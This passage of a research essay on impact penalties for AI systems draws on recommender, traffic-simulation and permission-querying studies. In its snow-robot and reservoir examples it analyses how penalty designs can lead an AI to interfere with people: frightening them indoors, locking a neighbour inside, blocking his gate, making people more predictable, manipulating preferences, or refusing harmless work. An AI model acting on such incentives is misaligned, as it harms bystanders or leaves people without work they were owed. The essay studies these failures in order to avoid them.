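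The method also needs a baseline for people, which here is an estimate of what the neighbour would have believed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to make this estimate. The most principled is to simulate the world under a trusted default policy, which requires a model of how she forms beliefs. A rougher way is to use a rule for how beliefs usually change. The simplest is to assume that her beliefs stay as they are, which requires no model of her but becomes less accurate over time. In the recommendation test, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the simulated policy slightly ahead. For effects that unfold over more than one step, experiments alone aren't enough, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

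The path-specific reward doesn't penalize honest mistakes, so designers would want to add an impact penalty. But the robot can lower that penalty by frightening the boy indoors, which gives it a new motive to influence people. The designers could remove this motive by leaving effects that pass through people out of the penalty, but then the robot would incur no penalty for the hedge. If they keep those effects in, the size of the penalty depends on how well they can predict what the neighbour and the boy would do.

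## Predicting people with learned models

A human model is a program that predicts what people will do in a given situation. Designers can write one by hand, like the fixed formula that controls the other cars in nuPlan, or train one on records of behaviour. The argument for training is that the takeover probability depends on the individual neighbour, so records of what he did last winter might reveal it where a general theory of neighbours would not.

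### Building and testing the model

The designers start by choosing whom to model. For the snow robot, they could model the neighbour, the owner who might restart it and the boy with the snowball. In the predictions, anyone they leave out doesn't react to anything.

They then fit each person's behaviour to what that person could observe. This is easy to get wrong, because a log usually contains only what a machine observed. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who brakes for an obstacle that the recording car can't see. The log contains the braking but not the obstacle, so a model trained on it learns that drivers sometimes brake for no reason. Similarly, if the robot's log doesn't record that the neighbour could see the robot, a model trained on it will predict that he stays indoors even after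 the robot has gone.

Next, the designers set the AI to no-op and simulate forward. At each step, every modelled person observes the simulated street and picks an action, and the street changes accordingly. The designers repeat this many times with different luck, and the share of runs in which the neighbour clears the path by eight is their estimate of q. (Small errors early in a run can grow later on, so short simulations are safer.)

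Last, the designers compare the forecasts with what happened on mornings when the robot really was idle, which they kept out of the training data. Suppose it broke down on 12 such mornings. A model that puts q at 0.88 predicts that the neighbour cleared the path on about 11 of them, and one that puts q at 0.62 predicts about 7. Luck could easily shift either count by one or two, so 12 breakdowns are barely enough to choose between the models.

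Ordinary mornings are much more common than breakdowns, but for the reason Lucas gave, they are a poor test of what the neighbour does when the robot is idle. Breakdowns show only how he reacts to a sudden failure.

### The noisily rational neighbour

A common human model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If clearing the path is worth Δ more to the neighbour than leaving it, after subtracting the effort, then

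q = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρΔ)).

The parameter ρ measures how rational he is. At ρ = 0, he is equally likely to pick either option, and as ρ grows, his probability of picking the better one approaches 1. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a rule of this kind to predict what people click on.

The forecast depends heavily on ρ. If Δ is 1, q is 0.88 when ρ is 2 and 0.62 when ρ is 0.5. The robot's impact on the path, 1 − q, is therefore 0.12 in the first case and 0.38 in the second, although the neighbour wants a clear path equally in both.

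Records of his choices can't determine ρ separately from Δ, because the formula contains only their product, ρΔ. If he comes out on 88% of idle mornings, the product is 2. He might care moderately and choose carefully (Δ = 1, ρ = 2), or care a lot and choose carelessly (Δ = 4, ρ = 0.5). The difference affects predictions when Δ changes. If the town introduces a fine that makes leaving the snow worse by 1, q rises to 0.98 for the careful neighbour but only to 0.92 for the careless one.

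The prediction also depends on how the designers list the options. Suppose they split "stay in" into staying in the kitchen and staying in the living room, each worth as much as staying in was before. Under this rule, every option gets its own share of the probability, so q falls from 0.88 to 0.79 for ρ = 2, and from 0.62 to 0.45 for ρ = 0.5, even though the neighbour hasn't changed. The model's advantage is that designers can see and debate these assumptions, which is much harder with a large neural network.

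### Imagining oneself in the neighbour's place

The formula needs a value for Δ, which the neighbour may never have stated. An AI could try to estimate it by imagining itself in his position. Tong and colleagues built an agent that does something similar for the person trapped in a water vat. The ability to reason about what others think and want is called theory of mind.

The agent learns from its own moves how much reward it could collect from each situation on the board, under a set of randomly generated reward functions. To judge how an action affects the trapped person, it puts itself in that person's position and calculates how much better or worse off it would be after the action than after a no-op, averaged over all the random reward functions. The agent can climb into a vat and become trapped for the rest of the round, so it has experience of how being trapped reduces the reward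 it can collect.

The random rewards remove the need to assume that other people share the agent's goal. An earlier method, Empathy DQN, made that assumption and performed poorly when a rescue required a detour, whereas Tong and colleagues' agent made the detour.

This agent estimates how good a situation is for someone but doesn't predict what they will do. A designer could put its estimates into the formula for q, but an AI's experience may be a bad guide to a human's. Suppose the neighbour values a clear path at 1.5 and the effort of shovelling at −2, so Δ is −0.5. A robot with a strong motor might value the effort at −0.1, which makes Δ 1.4. With ρ at 2, the robot would predict that he comes out with probability 0.94 instead of the true 0.27, so its penalty would be far too small.

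### Imitating recorded behaviour

In imitation, the designers train a neural network to reproduce what people did in each recorded situation, then let it act in the people's place. This doesn't require working out what people want. Some of the most systematic tests of this approach come from road traffic.

In Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark, a model receives one second of real traffic and has to produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds for every car, cyclist and pedestrian in the scene. Only one future happened, so the benchmark scores how much probability the 32 versions give to the recorded one, using features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and whether anyone leaves the road. Collisions and leaving the road each count for a quarter of the score, and the other eight features share the remaining half (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025, *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style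 Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*).

They trained their own model, SMART-R1, to imitate recorded traffic, then trained it further with the benchmark's score as the reward. It ranked first when they submitted it, with a score of 0.7858. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) still place it above the other models they list in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*. Waymo announces no formal competition for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, although the leaderboards remain open.

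Two other papers allow a comparison with models that don't simply imitate. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) covers SUMO, a simulator with hand-written rules. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), drivers learn to pursue rewards by practising against copies of themselves, with or without some human data.

| How the simulated road users choose | Score | Source |
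|---|---|---|
| They keep a constant velocity | 0.40 | Lu and colleagues |
| They follow SUMO's hand-written rules | 0.65 | *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* |
| They pursue rewards, without human data | 0.68 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
| They pursue rewards, with some human data | 0.725 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
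| They imitate 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
| They imitate, with extra training on the score (SMART-R1) | 0.786 | Pei and colleagues |
| They repeat the recorded future exactly | 0.83 | Lu and colleagues |

Waymo revises the scoring every year, and these figures don't all come from the same version, so small differences mean little. Still, it seems fairly clear that models that imitate drivers come closer to real traffic than hand-written rules or reward-seeking models do, and the best models score not far below the recorded future. The reward-seeking models lose most on details of movement, such as speed and acceleration, but they collided less and reached their destinations more often than the imitators. For an impact penalty, predicting whether the neighbour clears the path may matter more than predicting how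 fast he shovels.

The test scenes are not in the training data, but they resemble the scenes that are. Waymo requires competitors to model its car separately from everyone else, so that engineers can later replace the car's software with a new version. A designer could use this separation to insert a car that does nothing. But the score compares each simulation only with the recorded traffic, in which the car was driving as usual, so a model could top the leaderboard without anyone having checked how its simulated pedestrians react to an idle car.

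A higher score isn't always an improvement either. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) reports that measurement noise makes a real car appear to hit the edge of the road in about 6% of the scenes its researchers checked. Simulated drivers that avoid this false collision lose points. When Wang and colleagues used safety rules to choose among a model's possible moves, the collision rate fell from 4.7% to 4.2%, but the realism score also fell, from 0.765 to 0.761. Their main method, which trains a second network to recognise unreasonable behaviour in the full scene, cut collisions by 31.2%.

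An impact penalty needs simulated people who make mistakes as often as real people do. If they knock over fences too often, the baseline has too many broken fences, and the robot can break one with little penalty. If they never knock one over, a neighbour's ordinary accident looks like something the robot caused. By the eighth second of Lu and colleagues' simulations, road users were off the road 1.3 to 1.9 times as often as in the recordings.

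Lu and colleagues also tried to learn what distinguishes one driver from another. Their model estimates from each driver's recorded movements how much weight that driver puts on safety, staying on the road, low speed and gentle acceleration. Speed and acceleration show up at every moment, so the model learned to adjust them easily. Near-collisions are rare, and its control over safety was much weaker. A neighbour also rarely has to respond to a missing robot, so even with months of data about his habits, a model may predict that he would do what the average person does. In an early version of Lu and colleagues' model, asking for lower speeds brought 76% of the simulated road users to a standstill.

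Language models could help with rare situations, because their training text describes many events that no camera on the street has recorded. Centaur, presented in 2025, is a language model trained further on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. It predicts the choices of participants it hasn't seen, and its makers also tested it on altered and unfamiliar tasks. Critics object that a model can predict choices well without reaching them the way people do, in which case it may fail when conditions change. Other researchers build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would, based on that person's earlier answers. But a twin of the neighbour would at best predict what he would say about shovelling. Many people who say they would clear the path by seven don't, so the designers would still need to check the twin's predictions against what happens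 in real breakdowns.

### A recommender that predicts its effect on users

Carroll and colleagues come closest to a complete version of this construction, with a learned human model, a baseline and a penalty. They study recommender systems, which choose the videos, articles or products that a website shows. A recommender that maximizes engagement over a long period can get more of it by changing what people like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues want to predict these changes before deployment and penalize the recommender for the ones that wouldn't have happened anyway.

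Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers train a network to estimate what a user currently likes from the user's history of recommendations and choices. The noisily rational choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network until its estimates explain the choices that users actually made. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it make a recommendation, sample the user's response from the model, add both to the history and repeat.

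The paper's ideal baseline is a person who can see all the available content and choose freely. Since no such person exists, the paper instead uses a recommender that picks items at random, and calls the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". It also uses a cruder baseline in which the user's preferences never change.

The deviation measure compares how much users value the items they chose with how much they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed as in the baseline. If a user now values a chosen video at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 after a period of random recommendations, the deviation is 0.7. In training, the recommender's reward for each chosen item is the sum of the item's values under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and their natural preferences, which are those they would have developed in the baseline.

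Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because they needed to know the true preferences. The users followed an economic model in which people drift towards preferences that they expect to be easy to satisfy. The network learned from 7,500 ten-step histories, without access to that model. On 2,500 other histories, it estimated preferences about as well as a method that was given the exact model of how they changed. Its estimates remained fairly accurate even when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong rule for how users make choices.

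The model also forecast how preferences across the whole population would develop under random recommendations, and its forecast resembled the true development. This is better evidence for an impact baseline than a traffic score is, because the model had to predict behaviour under a policy that was absent from its training data.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty. Some practised on the original simulated users and others only on the learned model. The total in this table is the sum of the three values:

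| Recommender | Value by current preferences | True total | Total estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, practised on the original users | 7.49 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, practised on the original users | 5.28 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, practised on the learned model | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, practised on the learned model | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty reduced engagement but kept users much closer to both baselines. A recommender trained only on the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the original users. This is encouraging because designers can't let a manipulative system experiment on real people.

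However, the model's estimates were much too high for the recommenders without a penalty. It estimated a total of 7.17 for one whose true total was 3.36. The items chosen under the other recommender were worth −1.09 by users' natural preferences, but the model estimated +2.05. These recommenders probably pushed users into states that were rare in the training histories. The model still ranked both penalized recommenders above both unpenalized ones, but its largest errors were overestimates for the systems that manipulated people most.

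Real users may also be harder to predict. Carroll and colleagues expect users' preferences to depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on the available content, so a model might need much more data. The penalty can discourage harmless changes too. For example, someone who comes to love chess through good recommendations has departed from the baseline if random recommendations would never have led them to it.

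The random recommender baseline leaves out the hardest part of modelling an idle AI, which is predicting what people would do without its recommendations. Users still get a list at every step and choose from it, and none of them closes the website, asks a friend or switches to a competitor. The baseline is close to Alex Turner's suggestion of comparing an AI with a "dumber" policy. For the snow robot, the equivalent would be a robot that clears random patches of the street. That comparison might be sensible, but it doesn't predict what the neighbour would do with no robot.

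### What past behaviour can't settle

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much observers can infer from an agent's past behaviour about its choices in new conditions. They focus on AI systems, but their mathematics applies to any agent that uses a consistent model of causes and effects to choose what it expects to be best. They assume that observers can measure what the agent wants, and that the agent is right about the effects of its actions in familiar conditions. These assumptions make prediction easier than it usually is with people.

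In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that is also affected by the patient's blood pressure. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that agree on everything observed so far but lead the AI to prefer different treatments for these new patients. An observer can't tell from the AI's record which model it uses.

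They also prove exactly when a record is enough to rule out an action. Suppose the neighbour either shovels or stays in, and ends each morning either content or discontent. For this simple case, their condition says that a record rules out staying in if and only if

P(robot idle and he is content, if he always shovels) + P(robot idle and he is discontent, if he always stays in) > 1.

If his choice doesn't affect whether the robot is idle, neither probability can be larger than the share of recorded mornings on which it was idle. The record can therefore rule something out only if the robot was idle on more than half of those mornings. If it was idle on 5% of them, the two probabilities add up to at most 0.1.

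The condition is strict because idle mornings may differ from other mornings in ways nobody recorded. Perhaps the robot broke down only in extreme cold, when shovelling was miserable and few people needed the path. The neighbour's behaviour then wouldn't show what he would do if somebody switched the robot off on a mild day. If the designers run an experiment in which they switch the robot off on randomly chosen mornings, and the neighbour learns what to expect from such mornings, they can work out from the data which choice is better for him.

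Another theorem by Bellot and colleagues shows that if an agent knows something will change, but not how, no record of its behavior can rule out any action. "The robot is idle" can be just as vague, because it leaves open why the robot stopped and whether it will be back tomorrow. More information about the new conditions helps, but may not be enough. When Bellot and colleagues specified how common high blood pressure was among a new group of patients, their bounds still didn't rule out either treatment.

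A designer can make a useful forecast despite these limits on certainty. The two models in the medical example only have to be logically possible, and one of them may be far-fetched. Most people who find a buried path and no robot will behave in one of a few familiar ways. Bellot and colleagues also show that assumptions about causes can narrow the range of possible behaviour, such as assuming that nothing hidden affects both the robot's breakdowns and the neighbour's wish for a clear path. But the forecast then depends partly on those assumptions, and collecting more records of a working robot won't test them.

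## Assuming the best, the worst or a range

A learned model still produces a single value for q, which can depend on assumptions that designers can't check against any record. If 0.88 and 0.62 both fit everything they know about the neighbour, basing the penalty on either one is arbitrary. They can instead keep every human model consistent with the evidence and calculate the penalty under each.

An optimistic assumption uses the model in which people are most helpful and careful, and a pessimistic one uses the model in which they are least so. A robust assumption keeps all the models, which gives a range of penalties. The designers then need a rule for deciding based on that range.

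### Optimism can raise or lower the penalty

A designer who wants a cautious robot might think it safest to assume the worst of people. Suppose the neighbour could be helpful or careless. If the robot stays idle, a helpful neighbour clears the path on 80% of mornings and knocks over the bins on 10%, while a careless one clears the path on 20% and knocks over the bins on 50%. When the robot goes out, it always clears the path, and it also knocks over the bins if it takes the corner too fast. For each of these effects, the robot's impact is 1 minus the probability that the neighbour would have caused it if the robot had stayed idle.

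| What the robot does | Impact if the neighbour is helpful | Impact if he is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the path | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Knocks over the bins | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Assuming the worst of the neighbour makes the penalty for useful work four times as large and cuts the penalty for damage by almost half, the opposite of what the designer wanted. Assuming the best works better here, because the robot gets a small penalty for doing what a good neighbour would do and a large one for doing what he would avoid. An optimistic baseline describes how people should behave more than how they do, but this result makes it tempting as a general policy.

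Optimism about other people's competence lowers the penalty when they would have brought about the same change anyway, and raises it when they would have prevented or avoided it. For example, if a competent owner would reliably restart a dangerous AI, the damage is almost certain in the baseline too, so the AI receives little penalty for causing it.

Designers who want the worst case therefore have to calculate each action's penalty under every human model and keep the largest, rather than assume the least competent people. In the table, the largest penalty for clearing the path is 0.8, under the careless neighbour model, and the largest for knocking over the bins is 0.9, under the helpful neighbour model.

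### A neighbour between 0.2 and 0.8

Suppose the designers know only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The robot's impact on the path, 1 − q, then also lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With the usual reward of 0.5 and β of 1, going out is worth between −0.3 and 0.3, and staying in is worth 0, so the interval alone doesn't determine whether the robot should go out.

If the designers use the largest penalty, the robot goes out only for a reward above 0.8. If they use the smallest, any reward above 0.2 is enough. They can also take an average, which is 0.5 if they consider every value of q in the interval equally likely.

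Minimax regret is another option. Regret is the difference between what the robot gets and what it would have got from the best choice, given the neighbour it actually has. Call the reward R, and suppose it is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the robot goes out and q is 0.2, it gets R − 0.8 when it could have had 0 by staying in, so its regret is 0.8 − R. If it stays in and q is 0.8, it has missed R − 0.2. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest possible regret is smaller, so the robot goes out if

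0.8 − R < R − 0.2,

which means that R must be above 0.5.

| Rule | Reward above which the robot goes out |
|---|---|
| Smallest penalty | 0.2 |
| Average, with all values of q equally likely | 0.5 |
| Minimax regret | 0.5 |
| Largest penalty | 0.8 |

The average and minimax regret agree here only because the designers gave every value the same weight. Suppose they think that q is either 0.2 or 0.8, and that 0.2 is three times as likely. The average penalty rises to 0.65, so a robot with a reward of 0.6 stays in. Under minimax regret it still goes out, because that rule doesn't use probabilities. This is a drawback if the designers have good evidence for their probabilities, but not if they would have to make them up.

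Using the largest penalty also gives unlikely models a lot of influence. If the designers include a model of a neighbour who never comes out, with a probability of one in a million, the largest penalty rises from 0.8 to 1, while the average hardly changes.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares minimax regret with maximin, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. In its experiments, where the reward was uncertain, the regret-based plans came much closer than the maximin plans to the best possible plan for the true reward, though maximin took less time to compute. But the paper measured success by regret, which favours a method built to limit it.

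### The same neighbour in both worlds

An idle robot should get no penalty, since the actual world and the baseline are the same. But if a program calculates the worst case separately for each world, it can pair the careless neighbour with the actual world, where the path is clear with probability 0.2, and the helpful one with the baseline, where the probability is 0.8. The robot then gets a penalty of 0.6 for doing nothing.

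With a reward of 0.5, the robot now gets −0.3 for going out and −0.6 for staying in, so it goes out to avoid the penalty for idleness. If the deviation measure covers only the path, the robot can do better still by locking the neighbour in his house and tossing a coin to decide whether to clear the snow. The path is then clear with probability 0.5 whichever neighbour lives there, which is at most 0.3 from the baseline. The robot's average reward of 0.25 minus the penalty of 0.3 leaves it with −0.05, so an attempt to be cautious has given it a reason to interfere.

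To avoid this, the designers choose one human model h, use it in both worlds, and only then look for the largest difference:

penalty = largest value, over all h, of d(actual world with h; baseline with h).

The neighbour has the same character in both worlds, but he may still act differently because he sees a working robot in only one. Doing nothing now gives a difference of 0 under every model, so the largest difference is also 0. The coin toss would still get −0.05, which is worse than staying in.

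The designers should also use the same model of the neighbour for everything the robot does. Suppose the robot clears the path and knocks over the bins on the same morning. Its total impact is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 with the helpful neighbour and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 with the careless one, so the largest penalty is 1.3. Taking the worst case for the path and the bins separately would give 1.7, which is more than the total with either neighbour.

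For chance events, Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, so that luck averages out. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this method. Averaging makes sense for luck, but averaging over human models too would hide the range that a robust assumption is supposed to keep. If a neighbour tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to come out, the impact is 0.5. If he is instead equally likely to be someone who always comes out or someone who never does, the average is still 0.5, but the largest penalty is 1.

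### When nobody knows what other people want

Designers can be just as unsure about what is good for bystanders. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) represents this uncertainty with a set of value functions and a probability for each. A value function gives the total reward that somebody can expect from each state onwards. The set can describe several people or several guesses about one person.

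When the agent finishes its task, it gets a bonus for the state it leaves behind. The bonus can be the average value of that state over all the value functions, or the lowest value any of them gives it. Another version caps each value at its level in the starting state before averaging, so the agent loses reward by making things worse but gains none by making them better. A "caring coefficient" sets the weight of the bonus.

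In one experiment, six agents entered the board at different places, and all wanted to play with the same doll. The first agent played with it and then chose where to leave it. With a bonus based on the average, the agent left the doll as close as possible to most of the others. With the lowest value, it chose the spot that made the longest walk as short as possible. With the capped average, it left the doll where it had been, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent. Without any bonus, it took the doll away.

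An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (2021) suggests that using the lowest value may help to avoid rare disasters. But the lowest value measures only the worst outcome, so it can miss a large loss elsewhere. Suppose one neighbour's value is −10 regardless of what the robot does, while the robot reduces another's from 8 to 0. The lowest value is −10 before and after, so this measure does not penalise the robot for the harm. A penalty that takes the largest loss under any value function would count the full loss of 8.

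The paper's kitchen tests show why the set should include people who differ from the agent. One agent judged the kitchen by what it could do there itself, so it spent only one step cleaning up after using peanuts. The next cook had an allergy and couldn't work there. Another agent used the next cook's value function and spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen, so the cook could start straight away. The first agent made the same kind of mistake as the robot with the strong motor, which underestimates how tiring shoveling is.

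These agents were mostly certain of what others wanted, though, and even in the doll experiment the set was small. The others also follow fixed policies and act only after the first agent has finished, so none of them responds to an idle machine. In the snow example, what the neighbour wants affects both how much he values a clear path and whether he would shovel it, so a designer would need each model in the set to specify both.

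Another test shows how much extra effort it can take to cover every possibility. The agent had to put away a key that one of five others might need next, and not all of them could enter every room. With a caring coefficient of 1, the agent left the key where two of the five could reach it. At 5, it walked a little further, to a place that four could reach. The agent needed a coefficient of 25 before it would walk to the distant spot that all five could reach.

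### When worst cases stop useful work

The main objection to planning for the worst case is that the less the designers know, the less the robot does. If they know nothing about the neighbour, q can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the largest penalty for clearing the path is 1. The robot then stays in for any reward below 1. The penalty is largest if the neighbour never comes out, so the possibility that nobody else will clear the snow stops the robot from clearing it.

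Lowering β weakens every other penalty too. With a reward of 0.5 and a largest impact of 0.8, the robot goes out only if β is below 0.625. The penalty for knocking over the bins then falls from 0.9 to less than 0.57. Lindner and colleagues describe the same dilemma in environments where small actions have large, unpredictable effects.

Designers of self-driving cars have had to deal with this objection in practice. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing to guarantee that none of the cars around it will hit it. According to Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a car that had to avoid all such situations would never leave the parking lot. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, has the car plan for the worst behaviour that it would be reasonable to expect. For a car following another in the same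 lane, the minimum safe distance is

vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time, after which it brakes by at least b. B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, ρ is 1 second, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 4. The safe distance is 41.5 metres if B is 5, 56.5 metres if B is 8, and 81.5 metres if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that assuming instant stops means treating every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. But if B is too low and the front car brakes harder than assumed, their proof of safety no longer holds and the cars may crash. The researchers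 want regulators to set such values.

They also reject the idea that a careful car should never affect other road users. Such a car could change lanes only when the gap was large enough that nobody else had to adjust, so it would block traffic. An impact penalty with a very high β would have a similar result.

The engineering association IEEE (2022) has since published a standard, IEEE 2846, with a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users may reasonably do. Weast, who worked on it, says in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that the group had to give up on perfect safety because that would mean driving at 5 miles per hour or not at all. Later guidance from IEEE (2024) covers how to choose and check values for these assumptions. The IEEE working group says the standard doesn't guarantee safety in every scenario or deal with prediction errors.

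Designers could agree on similar limits for bystanders, for example that a healthy adult with a shovel clears a shared path on between 20% and 80% of mornings. This would stop one far-fetched model from determining the penalty. These limits would be harder to set than those for braking, however. Harder braking by the car in front is always worse for the car behind, so the braking B needs only an upper limit. The takeover probability q needs both an upper and a lower limit, because the penalty for damage can be largest when the neighbour is assumed to be helpful, and the penalty for useful work can be largest when the neighbour is assumed to be unhelpful. Engineers can also measure how hard cars brake, whereas q describes mornings when the robot stayed idle, which may be rare.

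### Asking for permission

Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, instead of subtracting it. With q between 0.2 and 0.8, the robot would need to ask only if its reward was also between 0.2 and 0.8. Under any of the models, it should go out if the reward is above that range and stay in if it is below.

It also makes more sense for the robot to ask the neighbour whether he minds it clearing the path than whether he would have come out. If he says he wouldn't have come out, the robot's impact is 1 and it stays in, even though he would have liked a clear path.

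*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing questions of this kind. In its example, a robot has to turn off a switch. On the way it might dirty a carpet, move boxes that could contain something fragile, or open doors. It knows it may change some things and must leave others alone, and it treats everything else as forbidden until the user gives permission. It may interrupt the user once to ask about a limited number of things.

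The robot first works out which permissions could matter. It doesn't ask about a box that no best route would involve. For each remaining question, it calculates the most it could lose by asking that question instead of a different one. It then asks the question for which this largest loss is smallest.

Suppose the snow robot earns 0.5 by its usual route, 0.9 if it may drive across the lawn, and 0.8 if it may move a bench, and it can ask permission for only one of these two changes. If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that the lawn is forbidden but the bench would have been allowed, so it earns 0.3 less than it could have. If it asks about the bench, the worst case is that the bench is forbidden but the lawn would have been allowed, so it earns 0.4 less. It therefore asks about the lawn, where the worst-case loss is smaller. A badly chosen question can make the robot less efficient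 but not less safe, because it never changes anything without permission.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 trials on a small board with randomly placed carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and needed much less computing time. A simpler method that built its question one step at a time often did as well when the robot could ask about very few carpets or almost all of them, but did worse for numbers in between. In a follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the robot knows of no safe route at the start, so it has to keep asking until it finds one or proves that none exists.

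The robot is the only thing that moves in these tests, so it never has to consider what anyone else would do if it stayed idle. On a street, people's permission may depend on what others would have done. A neighbour might be glad to have the robot clear the path, unless the boy next door was about to shovel it for pocket money. Zhang and colleagues also rule out asking about everything, because users would find it unbearably tedious.

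Designers can reduce the number of questions by assuming the worst case only for harmful changes. Lindner and colleagues argue that deviation measures need to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Their example is an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. It may choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases more of something harmless, such as oxygen. If the snow robot's designers mark a clear path as harmless and overturned bins as damage, the robot can clear the path for any value of q and still gets the full penalty of 0.9 for the bins. But the designers then have to list in advance which changes count as damage, which a general impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

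## How a wrong prediction about others changes the penalty

Designers who don't plan for the worst case have to trust a single forecast of q. If it is wrong, the AI may refuse harmless work or do something destructive.

### Too timid and too bold

Suppose the snow robot has its usual reward of 0.5 and β of 1. The neighbour would clear the path on 90% of mornings if the robot stayed idle, but the robot's human model predicts only 10%. The robot would change very little by clearing the path, but it expects a penalty of 0.9, which is more than its reward, so it stays in its shed.

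Suppose another AI manages a reservoir and earns 0.5 for draining it to inspect the dam. Let q be the chance that somebody else would have drained it anyway. The staff would probably have left the reservoir full, so q is 0.1, but the AI's model estimates it at 0.9. The AI therefore expects a penalty of only 0.1, which is less than the reward, and drains the reservoir.

| Act | True q | Forecast q | Net value by the forecast | Net value by the true q |
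|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the path | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Draining the reservoir | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The second mistake is much worse than the first, because the neighbour will probably clear the path himself, while the reservoir may take months to refill. The formula rates them as equally bad because the deviation measure gives a cleared path and an empty reservoir the same value.

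Many forecasting errors don't change the robot's decision. With these numbers it goes out whenever its forecast is above 0.5, so a forecast of 0.6 for a neighbour whose true q is 0.95 still leads to the right decision. An error matters only if 0.5 lies between the forecast and the true q. The loss is then at most β times the error, so small errors cause small losses. For example, if the forecast is 0.51 and the true q is 0.49, the robot goes out when it should have stayed in, and loses 0.01.

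When an AI has many options, a model that errs equally often in both directions can still make it too bold. Suppose the AI knows ten ways to earn 0.5, all destructive and each with a true q of 0.1. For each one, the model has an independent 5% chance of putting q at 0.9. The chance that at least one looks harmless is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and the AI will choose that one. More options also make excessive caution less likely, because an AI with ten harmless options needs only one correct forecast to act.

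### Keeping people where the model expects them

A wrong forecast can also restore the agent's incentive to interfere. If the model in the sushi environment wrongly predicted that the human would sit still, the dish would survive in the inaction baseline, and the agent could lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. An inaction baseline works like a starting-state baseline for anyone wrongly predicted to do nothing. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model, which rules out this error, and left baselines without a model to future work.

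On the snowy street, suppose the neighbour leaves for work at half past seven whether or not the robot is running, and the deviation measure records where he is at eight. The model wrongly predicts that he would be at home then if the robot stayed idle. If the robot lets him leave, his absence adds 1 to the penalty. If it piles snow against his gate so that he stays at home, his location matches the baseline and the robot avoids that penalty. If the model instead wrongly predicts that he would be outside shovelling, the robot can reduce its penalty by ringing his doorbell until he comes out.

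The robot has this motive to block the gate only if its model of the actual world is more accurate than the one behind the baseline. If it used the same wrong model for both, it would expect him to stay at home anyway and see no reason to stop him. But the robot can watch him putting on his boots, and after a few mornings it will have learned that its penalty rises whenever he leaves, while the baseline may still predict that he stays at home.

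A moderately wrong model may do no harm. Suppose the model predicts with probability m that he will stay at home, and the penalty compares probabilities. Letting him leave then adds m to the penalty, and keeping him in adds 1 − m. If the pile of snow itself adds 0.2, blocking the gate gives the lower penalty only when m is above 0.6.

### Two tosses for one decision

Even with the correct q, the penalty can go wrong if designers handle chance badly. Suppose q is 0.5 and the robot stays idle. The designers compare what the neighbour actually does with a simulated baseline in which a coin toss decides for him. The toss is independent of his actual choice, so the two disagree on half of all mornings, and the robot has an expected penalty of 0.5 for doing nothing. Going out has the same expected penalty but also earns a reward of 0.5, for a total of 0. The robot therefore goes out, because staying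 in would total −0.5.

Two independent draws disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 when q is 0.9. The robot can lower this to 0.1 by making sure the neighbour always comes out, because then only the baseline varies. Independent draws therefore give an AI an incentive to make people more predictable. The penalties also add up across people, so an idle robot can expect a penalty of 10 if the deviation measure covers twenty people who each decide by coin toss.

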